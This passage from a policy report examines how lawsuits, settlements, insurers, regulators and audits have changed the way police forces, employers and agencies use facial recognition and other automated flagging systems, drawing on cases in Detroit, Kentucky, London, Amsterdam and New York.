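Woodruff's lawsuit coincided with the largest change in Detroit's behaviour, but it has not led to damages. Insurance Journal (2025) reports that a judge ruled for the detective in August 2025, finding that she had not immediately known of evidence that would have ruled Woodruff out. Woodruff's lawyer planned to appeal. The lack of damages somewhat supports Levinson's view that governments respond more to political consequences than to payments. But the city could not have known in 2023 that it would win, and it offered Woodruff a settlement, so the fear of paying may still have influenced it.

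### Less use and fewer errors

Fewer searches almost certainly mean fewer wrongful arrests, but not necessarily more reliable searches. All three publicly known wrongful arrests in Detroit came before August 2023. Police ran at least 323 searches in 2020, 2021 and the first half of 2023, and those led to one known wrongful arrest. At that rate, the roughly 68 searches since then would have led to about 0.2 wrongful arrests, so the lack of a new case doesn't show that accuracy has improved.

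The falling share of searches that produce a lead is more informative. An examiner chooses a face from the software's list, and a more selective examiner will send fewer leads to detectives. The share had already dropped from 68% to 43% before Woodruff sued, possibly in response to the earlier lawsuits. But worse pictures could have had the same effect, and the latest nine searches, which produced one lead, are too few to establish the current rate.

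The change may also have let some offenders escape. Facial recognition gave Detroit's detectives 95 leads in 2021 and one in 2025. If a quarter of the 95 leads had each helped police solve a violent crime they could not have solved otherwise, the city would now be leaving about 24 more such crimes unsolved each year. Detroit police have no statistics on how often the technology led to an arrest or conviction, so they can't say how many more crimes, if any, now go unsolved.

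### Arrests based on a match alone

In November 2026, a federal judge in Kentucky refused to dismiss a lawsuit against a detective who allegedly relied on a face match alone to identify a check fraud suspect. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) reports that the judge considered it unconstitutional to arrest someone on an uncorroborated AI conclusion, and denied the detective qualified immunity at this stage. Prosecutors had dropped the charges after the suspect showed that he was not at the bank when someone presented the check. The detective denies wrongdoing, and no court has yet decided whether he must pay.

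If other courts agree, wrongly arrested people will win more often, which would raise *q*, the chance of a successful claim. But one trial judge's ruling does not bind other courts, and it leaves police an easy way to protect themselves. Woodruff lost her case after a witness had picked her from a line-up, whereas the Kentucky detective allegedly had only the match. A line-up takes little effort and looks like corroboration, although it is a weak check on a face match. Police who add line-ups in response to these cases could reduce their legal risk without making many fewer mistakes. Detroit's settlement prevents this, but it applies only to Detroit.

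The judge also thought the Kentucky warrant might have failed if the detective had explained how he identified the suspect. The warrant application for Randal Reid's arrest also omitted this explanation, attributing the identification to "a credible source" without mentioning facial recognition. Police arrested Reid near Atlanta in 2022 for thefts in Louisiana, a state he had never visited. He spent six days in jail, and the Jefferson Parish Sheriff's Office paid him $200,000 in 2025 without admitting fault, according to Biometric Update's *Wrongful arrest in US linked to facial recognition error*.

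The $200,000 the office paid over the wrongful arrest was eight times the $25,000 contract it had signed for the software in 2019, so that one arrest cancelled any saving from using a cheap tool. The office had already reacted more than two years before it paid, when a deputy chief reminded commanders in January 2023 that a match needs supporting evidence. No published figures show whether detectives followed the reminder.

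In a much larger claim pending in North Dakota, Angela Lipps, the Tennessee grandmother jailed for almost six months, is suing the city of Fargo and a detective for $10 million. TechSpot's *Grandmother jailed for six months after facial recognition mistake* (2026) reports that she lost her home and car because she could not pay her bills from jail. The complaint alleges that the match came from the photo on the thief's fake ID, and that police in neighbouring West Fargo had considered the result too weak to support charges. It also alleges that Fargo's police had no policy, training or oversight for facial recognition.

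That last allegation matters because an American city owes damages under federal civil rights law only if its own policy, custom or poor training helped cause the violation. A city can therefore get some protection just by writing down a rule that a match is only a lead, which leaves any officer who breaks the rule as the defendant. The Florence police department in the Kentucky case had such a rule, according to the complaint.

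Lawsuits in one place have not prevented similar arrests elsewhere. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), which represented Williams, now counts at least 14 publicly known wrongful arrests. The Kentucky and Fargo arrests, and one in Florida described in CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition* (2026), happened between 2023 and 2025, after Oliver and Williams had sued. The ACLU's *Civil Rights Advocates Achieve the Nation's Strongest Police Department Policy* urged other forces to copy Detroit's rules, but the settlement does not require them to.

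### Police lists in Florida and London

The sheriff's office in Pasco County, Florida, used a points system to list people it considered likely to commit more crimes. A Tampa Bay Times investigation in 2020 found that almost 1,000 people had been on the list over five years, and that deputies repeatedly visited their homes and fined some families for things like uncut grass. One former deputy described the approach as "Make their lives miserable until they move or sue." Four residents sued in 2021.

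In December 2024 the sheriff's office admitted that it had violated the plaintiffs' constitutional rights, promised not to revive the programme and paid $105,000. That is about $105 for each person listed, too little to deter a sheriff who thinks the list works. The office had already dropped the programme before it settled, so, as in Detroit, the agreement's clearest contribution was to prevent the practice from returning.

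London's Metropolitan Police kept a similar list, the Gangs Violence Matrix, which scored people by the risk of violence they posed. It held about 3,800 names in 2017, many of them in the lowest risk category. In 2018, Britain's data protection regulator found serious breaches of the law and ordered changes. The campaign group Liberty then supported a court challenge, and in November 2022 the force accepted that the way it ran the list was unlawful. It agreed to remove more than 1,000 of the lowest-risk people, and abandoned the list in 2024.

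London is one of the few places where a legal challenge directly changed a decision threshold, since removing people with low scores raises the threshold. The challenge was a judicial review, which corrects unlawful decisions but seldom leads to damages. The force replaced the matrix with another risk assessment aimed at more violent offenders. Neither tool has a published error rate, so nobody can tell whether the new one wrongly lists a smaller share of people.

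### The order against Rite Aid

Rite Aid, an American pharmacy chain, used facial recognition in hundreds of shops between 2012 and 2020 to spot suspected shoplifters. According to a complaint by the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, the system produced thousands of false matches. In one five-day period, it gave over 900 alerts for a single person at more than 130 shops across the country. Staff followed customers, searched them or told them to leave, and in one case stopped and searched an 11-year-old girl. The agency said Rite Aid had not tested the system's accuracy before using it or tracked its false matches afterwards.

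In December 2023 the Federal Trade Commission announced an order that banned Rite Aid from using facial recognition for surveillance for five years. After that, the company would have to test any such system and shut it down if the risks could not be controlled. The agency acted on behalf of customers in general, so the order did not depend on any of them suing.

The order isn't evidence of how well this approach works, though, because Rite Aid had already switched its cameras off in 2020, while Reuters was investigating them, and it closed its last shops in 2025. It paid no fine to the agency. Other retailers may have taken the order as a warning, but there are no figures on whether they changed their thresholds.

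### Who pays the damages

Even when a court finds a police officer liable, the officer almost never pays. Joanna Schwartz's *Police Indemnification* (2014) examined payments in 81 American jurisdictions between 2006 and 2011. Governments paid 99.98% of the money that people won in civil rights cases against police. Officers contributed in fewer than one case in 200, and none paid more than $25,000.

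Losing qualified immunity would therefore cost the Kentucky detective little money if his employer pays for him, as employers usually do. A lawsuit can still harm an officer by causing stress or preventing a promotion, but Schwartz's figures don't measure those harms.

Insurers may have more influence over smaller police forces. In *How Private Insurers Regulate Public Police* (2017), the legal scholar John Rappaport used industry interviews to describe how insurers write model policies, inspect departments and offer training. Insurers can also raise premiums. In 2022 The Washington Post reported that police in St. Ann, Missouri, stopped chasing drivers over minor offences after an ultimatum from their insurer.

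An insurer sees claims from many departments, so it can notice a pattern that looks like isolated bad luck to each of them. It also has a direct financial reason to reduce errors, which Levinson doubted officials have. But Rappaport's evidence consists mainly of interviews and examples, and doesn't measure how much wrongful conduct falls when an insurer steps in. Most large cities pay claims from their own funds, so insurer oversight doesn't reach them. Facial recognition has produced few claims so far, so insurers have little reason to inspect how departments use it.

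Insurance can also make police too cautious. An insurer pays for a wrongful arrest but not for a crime that police fail to solve, so it would gain if a force stopped using facial recognition entirely, even if careful use would do more good than harm.

### New rules in Europe and Colorado

The European Union's new product liability directive covers software, including AI, that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. It makes the manufacturer strictly liable for harm from a defective product. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect when technical complexity makes it too hard to prove. These powers address the difficulty that Fernández Llorca and colleagues identified in cases about opaque software.

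Wrongly accused people will rarely benefit, however. The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property, and the loss or corruption of data. Financial loss, a breach of privacy or discrimination does not by itself create a claim. Someone who loses a month's benefits or spends a night in a cell would also have to show a covered harm, such as a diagnosed anxiety disorder. If one in 20 wrongly accused people suffered a covered harm, the other 19 would have no claim under the directive.

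The directive mainly targets developers. A police force or benefits agency becomes liable as a manufacturer only if it substantially modifies the product, and changing a threshold within the range the developer allows probably doesn't count. The organisation that decides how many false positives to accept would therefore usually pay nothing under the directive.

A second proposal, the AI liability directive, would have come closer to covering deployers. The European Commission proposed it in 2022 to help people who sued over careless use of AI. It would have let courts presume that the carelessness caused the system's harmful output, and order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. European data protection law still lets people claim compensation for distress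 from an organisation that misuses their data, but they have to prove that the organisation breached that law, and a wrong flag alone may not be a breach.

Colorado replaced its AI Act with a new law in 2026. Nguyen and colleagues explain that in discrimination cases over important automated decisions, the law divides fault between developers and deployers according to how much each contributed. That should encourage more care than a fixed split would, because either party can reduce its share by behaving better. But the provision applies only to claims under the state's antidiscrimination law, so it does not help people whom a system flags by mistake but without discrimination.

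Dividing fault can also leave victims without full compensation. Suppose a court awards 9,000 and finds an insolvent developer 60% at fault and the deployer 40%. If each party pays only for its own share, the victim gets 3,600 from the deployer. Under joint and several liability, a victim can collect the full award from any defendant at fault, so the deployer would owe 9,000. Nguyen and colleagues suggest a narrow rule of this kind for those who deploy or use generative AI without reasonable care. Applying it to automated flags would give deployers a stronger reason to avoid developers that can't pay damages.

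### Ranking the designs

Among the measures used against wrong flags, the evidence is strongest for court-backed limits on what deployers may do. The number of searches in Detroit has stayed low under such limits, Pasco cannot restart its visits, and London removed over 1,000 people from its list. However, much of the change in Detroit and Pasco came before the settlements, so the agreements did more to sustain the change than to start it.

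Pressure from insurers ranks next because it has changed police policies in specific cases, though none involved automated flags. Orders from regulators may work as well or better, since they don't depend on victims suing, but Rite Aid's closure leaves little evidence either way.

Damages paid to individuals rank lower. Detroit's searches rose while its first two lawsuits were pending, and TransUnion kept matching people by name alone after it lost the Cortez case. Damages might work much better if they were larger or more certain. Britain's scam rule, which requires payment in most cases without a lawsuit, was followed by a measured fall in the errors it covers, but none of the police forces in this report faces a similar rule for false positives. The European and Colorado rules rank last for now because they are too new to have produced results.

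## What changed after audits and inspections

An auditor can look for errors that nobody has reported, while a lawsuit over a wrong flag needs a victim who has found out about it. Audits differ in who commissions them, which errors they count, whether the public sees the results, and whether anyone can stop the system. Accurate figures alone may change little, since New York's police kept their gunshot sensors after auditors found that few alerts could be confirmed. One of the clearest improvements followed an academic test with no legal force.

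### Naming the companies

*Gender Shades* (2018), by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, tested three products that guess whether a face is male or female, from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii, which sells its product as Face++. It used photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries, sorted by sex and skin tone. All three products were wrong about fewer than 1% of lighter-skinned men but 21% to 35% of darker-skinned women. This gap didn't show in the overall error rates. Microsoft's product, for example, was wrong about only 6% of all the faces.

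Buolamwini and Gebru named the companies when they published the results. In August 2018, Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test for *Actionable Auditing* (2019) and added two companies, Amazon and Kairos.

| Company | Errors on darker-skinned women, first audit | Second audit |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| Amazon | not tested | 31.4% |
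| Kairos | not tested | 22.5% |

The three named companies had all released new versions by then, and these improved most for darker-skinned women, the group that the audit had highlighted. This is good evidence that naming companies works, but it wasn't an experiment. Nobody had tested Amazon and Kairos in the first round, so they may have been improving too, from a worse start. Accuracy for darker-skinned women also had the most room to improve, and the named companies could have tuned their products to a test they had already seen.

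Both audits tested developers' products, but a police force can still choose a low threshold when it uses a better product. In July 2018 the ACLU ran photographs of every member of Congress through Amazon's face-matching software at its default threshold of 80%. The software wrongly matched 28 of them with people in a set of 25,000 arrest photographs. Amazon replied that police should use 99%. A sheriff's office in Oregon that used the software then told the news site Gizmodo that it set no threshold.

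The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an American government laboratory, runs much larger tests. Developers submit algorithms voluntarily. NIST publishes the results by name but can't stop anyone from selling or using a product. The best algorithm failed to find someone in a large database in 4% of searches in 2014 and 0.2% in 2018. In 2019 NIST compared 189 algorithms and found that many produced 10 to 100 times as many false positives for Asian and African American faces as for white ones, though a few showed little difference.

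Large gaps between demographic groups remain even in very accurate software. CaraComp cites a Federation of American Scientists analysis of the top-performing software as of March 2025. That software's false positive rate for West African women over 65 was 358 times its rate for Eastern European men between 35 and 50. Both rates may be tiny, but if the lower one is one in a million comparisons, the higher is about one in 2,800, which still matters in a search of millions of photographs.

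### New York's hiring law

New York City was the first place to require bias audits of commercial algorithms. Under Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, employers who use certain software to screen applicants must hire an independent auditor every year, post the results on their websites and notify applicants. A wrongly rejected applicant bears the error much as a wrongly flagged benefit claimant does, although the employer also loses a good candidate.

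*Null Compliance* (2024) reports that 155 student investigators checked 391 employers a few months after the law took effect and found that only 18 had posted an audit and 13 a notice. The others may not have broken the law, because each employer decides whether the law covers its software. The law applies if the employer relies on the software's score alone, gives the score more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two employers with identical software can therefore have different duties, and an outsider can't tell which of them should have published an audit.

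By November 2024, Gerchick et al. (2025) had found 44 reports covering 116 audits. They found audits for about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue.

Employers had good reasons not to publish audits. The fine is $500 to $1,500 per violation per day, or at most $547,500 a year for a single continuing violation, and the city acted only on complaints. *Null Compliance* points out that a published audit could expose an employer to a discrimination suit that costs far more. Nearly all the published audits cleared 0.8, the usual rule of thumb for discrimination in American hiring. The software may have treated groups that evenly, or employers with worse results may not have published them.

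The audits also don't count wrong decisions. They report an impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by that of the group selected most often. If software advances 50% of men and 45% of women, the ratio for women is 0.9. Software that rejected people at random would score close to 1, however many good applicants it turned away. This law only requires employers to disclose the ratio, so a low one isn't illegal under it. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) adds that the city's rules leave the auditor to decide how to gain access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

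Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) reports that the law led some employers to stop using AI hiring software, although the city had not yet brought any enforcement actions. Whether applicants benefited is unclear, because no law requires employers to measure the bias of human recruiters.

New York State's comptroller then audited the city's enforcement and called it "ineffective" in December 2025, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). City officials had examined 32 companies and found one problem. State auditors found at least 17 possible violations at the same companies, according to AI Audits USA's *Local Law 144 statistics*. The city has since promised to look for violations without waiting for complaints.

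### Amsterdam's pilot

Amsterdam tested its welfare software, Smart Check, before relying on it. The software scored benefit applications and flagged those an investigator should examine. MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the Dutch newspaper Trouw described the project in a joint investigation in 2025.

The city deliberately left nationality, sex and age out of the Smart Check model. In a test on past cases, it still wrongly flagged non-Dutch applicants more often than Dutch ones. Engineers gave some training cases more weight than others, which greatly reduced the gap. When the city ran the model on about 1,600 real applications over three months in 2023, it was instead biased against Dutch applicants and women, wrongly flagging them more often. It also flagged more people than caseworkers did, without being better at finding the applications that needed investigation.

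Amsterdam cancelled the project that November, after spending about half a million euros. But Britain's benefits ministry kept using its model for benefit advances after finding a bias against older applicants. The difference may reflect what each organisation stood to lose. Amsterdam had no savings to give up, since the model did no better than its staff, and the city had not reorganised any work around it. The childcare benefit scandal had also shown Dutch politicians how much false accusations could harm them.

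The pilot shows why a test on old data isn't enough. If the city had stopped after the first correction, it would have launched the system believing it was fair. Some of the reversal may be chance, because a group's error rate in a three-month pilot can depend on a few dozen people.

### Britain's regulator and inspectors

According to Jones, ministers learned of the bias in the national police face search in October 2024. Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), heard about it only in late November 2025, 20 months after the Home Office received the draft findings. In *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), the ICO's deputy commissioner, Emily Keaney, called this "disappointing" given the regulator's regular contact with the Home Office and police.

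The ICO audited facial recognition at two Welsh police forces and in August 2025 expressed "a high level of assurance" in their processes, as Biometric Update's *ICO ‘encouraged’ by UK police facial recognition compliance with data protection law* reports. The ICO was checking whether the forces handled personal data properly, which a force can do while using software that is more often wrong about Black and Asian people. But a reader of the audit could easily have concluded that the technology was fair.

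The ICO went on to audit more forces. By August 2026 it had made 107 recommendations to five of them, and the forces had accepted every one at least in part (Winson, *Police forces must make sure there is clear senior oversight*). The recommendations covered senior oversight, training, record-keeping, how long forces keep images, and checks for accuracy and bias. But accepting a recommendation only commits a force to act on it, and a force can carry out many of these recommendations without reducing its false positives. Keaney said that "significant improvements are still needed" (quoted in Muncaster, 2026, *ICO Urges Police to Improve Data Governance in Facial Recognition Roll*).

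### Essex and its borrowed threshold

Essex Police had already paused its live facial recognition cameras when the ICO's auditors arrived in November 2025. Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex Police pause* reports that the campaign group Big Brother Watch had criticised the force's plan to set its threshold at 0.6 or above to treat ethnic groups equally. That figure came from a laboratory test of NEC's software, but Essex used Corsight's, so the test could not establish that 0.6 was a fair setting for Essex.

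Later tests of the Corsight software produced very different accuracy results. In the National Physical Laboratory's test, it recognised 89% of the people on a watchlist of 18,000, with one false positive per 5,700 faces. University of Cambridge researchers tested the force's own system with paid actors at its working threshold of 55, and it recognised only 50.7%, though false positives were extremely rare.

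Essex had reported one false alert in more than 383,000 faces. The laboratory's rate would have produced about 67, or about seven with a watchlist a tenth as long. The cameras may give lower scores to everyone in the street, which would explain both the missed actors and the small number of false alerts. An auditor who saw only the laboratory results would have overestimated the system's benefit and its harm to passers-by.

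### From "fully exploit" to a warning

The police inspectorate, HMICFRS, examined the face search twice in two years and drew attention to opposite errors. In 2025 it urged forces to "fully exploit" the technology and search available databases before closing any investigation, according to Biometric Update's *UK police urged to increase use of FRT*. It also praised the forces that searched most. This was close to a one-sided audit, because a force could do well by running more searches, regardless of what happened to people the software wrongly matched.

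Police ran over 250,000 searches in 2024 and 291,341 in the year to March 2026. The inspectorate may have contributed to the increase, but use was already growing fast. London's police ran more than ten times as many searches in 2024 as in 2019.

The Home Office then asked the inspectorate to find out whether the bias had affected anyone. *Summary accuracy and equitability evaluation of Cognitec FaceVACS-DBScan ID* reports that police were confident at the time that their training and procedures protected the public. The APCC, which represents elected police commissioners, disagreed and said that the lack of any known harm to an individual was "more by luck than design".

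The inspectorate's November 2026 report supports the commissioners. It found that some investigators did not know the lead-only rule and that, in a small number of cases, officers relied so heavily on a match that they took inappropriate action. Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026) adds that some users had searched with blurred pictures or pictures containing several faces. Forces also kept incomplete records of their searches, so it is hard to establish how many people the bias affected.

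### The planned British watchdog

A week before that report, the government announced a new watchdog for police use of facial recognition and similar technologies. The Home Office said the watchdog could, in extreme cases, seek a court injunction to stop a force that broke the rules from using the technology. Police would also have to use software that independent testers had checked for bias. The announcement doesn't mention a maximum false positive rate or a duty to publish thresholds.

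None of this is law yet, and Parliament had not received the bill by mid-November. William Webster, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, welcomed the plan in his *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026), but asked who would judge whether a technology works well enough and whether the watchdog would have enough money and expertise.

The ICO can already order an organisation to stop using personal data unlawfully. In February 2024 it made Serco Leisure, which runs sports centres, stop using facial recognition and fingerprints to track staff attendance. So the new watchdog's power would matter only if the watchdog were more willing than the ICO to use it against police.

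### What the EU will require of deployers

The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, puts duties on deployers as well as developers. Its "high-risk" category includes software that agencies use to grant, reduce or reclaim benefits, and software that police use to identify people from recorded images. Deployers must assign trained people to oversee these systems, keep logs for at least six months, and suspend any system they have reason to think endangers people's safety or fundamental rights. Before first using a system, public bodies must also assess whom it might harm. Police may not make a decision with adverse legal consequences for someone based on a face match alone, which makes the familiar policy of treating a match only as a lead legally binding.

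These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but EU lawmakers agreed that year to postpone them to 2 December 2027. Systems that public authorities already use can have until August 2030 to comply. Military systems are exempt.

The Act requires developers to state a high-risk system's accuracy in its instructions, but it doesn't require deployers to publish how often the system is wrong in use, and it sets no maximum false positive rate. The duty to suspend a dangerous system could have a large effect, but only if deployers notice the danger, and deployers that bear little of the harm often don't measure it.

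### Which features changed behaviour

| Audit | Commissioned by | Main measure | Results public | Who could stop the system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Gender Shades* | Researchers | Errors by sex and skin tone | Yes, by company | The companies |
| New York hiring audits | Employers | Selection rates | If the employer posts them | The employer |
| Amsterdam pilot | The city | Wrong flags by group | Yes | The city |
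| ICO police audits | The regulator | Handling of personal data | Yes | The force or the ICO |
| 2026 police inspection | The Home Office | Checks, records and bias | Yes | The forces |

The evidence for naming companies is the strongest, because the same test measured them before and after they were named. But naming probably works best on companies whose customers can go elsewhere. A police force has no competitors, and the British national database kept running outdated software although a newer version was available.

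Publishing findings seems to matter mainly because it lets other people act. British police chiefs privately raised their threshold and then lowered it again. After the Home Office published the bias findings, the regulator demanded answers and the inspectorate investigated, but police still have not disclosed the threshold. Detroit's court-ordered audit of past arrests can't have a similar effect until the public sees its findings.

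The errors an audit measures also limit what it can change. Amsterdam measured how many of its system's flags were wrong, so officials had to decide whether to accept those errors. In New York, employers could comply fully without learning how many good applicants they had rejected.

The effect of the power to suspend a system is harder to judge, because Amsterdam and Essex both stopped their own systems without being forced to by an outside body. In theory, this power should strongly influence deployers, because they lose the benefits of a suspended system even if no victim sues. Suppose a system is worth 1 million a year to a police force, and better checks would cost 50,000. A one in ten chance of losing the system for a year means an expected loss of 100,000, so the force pays for the checks. If a watchdog acts only in extreme cases and the chance is one in 100, the expected loss is 10,000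 and the force has little reason to pay.

### When an audit protects the system

Critics say an audit can make a system look legitimate without changing how many people it wrongly flags. Australian ministers, for example, used the Ombudsman's 2017 report to defend Robodebt. The Welsh audit carried a similar risk. Senior officers in London and South Wales had told a parliamentary committee in 2023 that they chose people for watchlists by category of crime, without assessing the threat each person posed. Computer Weekly notes that it is unclear whether any of the ICO's recommendations addressed this practice.

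Reassurance can also help a deployer expand its use of a system. The British government announced its new safeguards after an £11 million investment to triple the number of live facial recognition vans. If the safeguards halved the rate of false alerts while the number of faces scanned tripled, the number of people wrongly flagged would still rise by half.

The objection doesn't justify having no audits. Without the laboratory's tests, nobody outside the police would have known about the bias in the national database, and the inspectorate would have had much less reason to revisit a technology it had just recommended. The objection is strongest against audits that check only paperwork. An auditor could answer much of it by publishing the threshold, the number of people wrongly flagged and the share of flags that reviewers overturn, and measuring all three again a year later.
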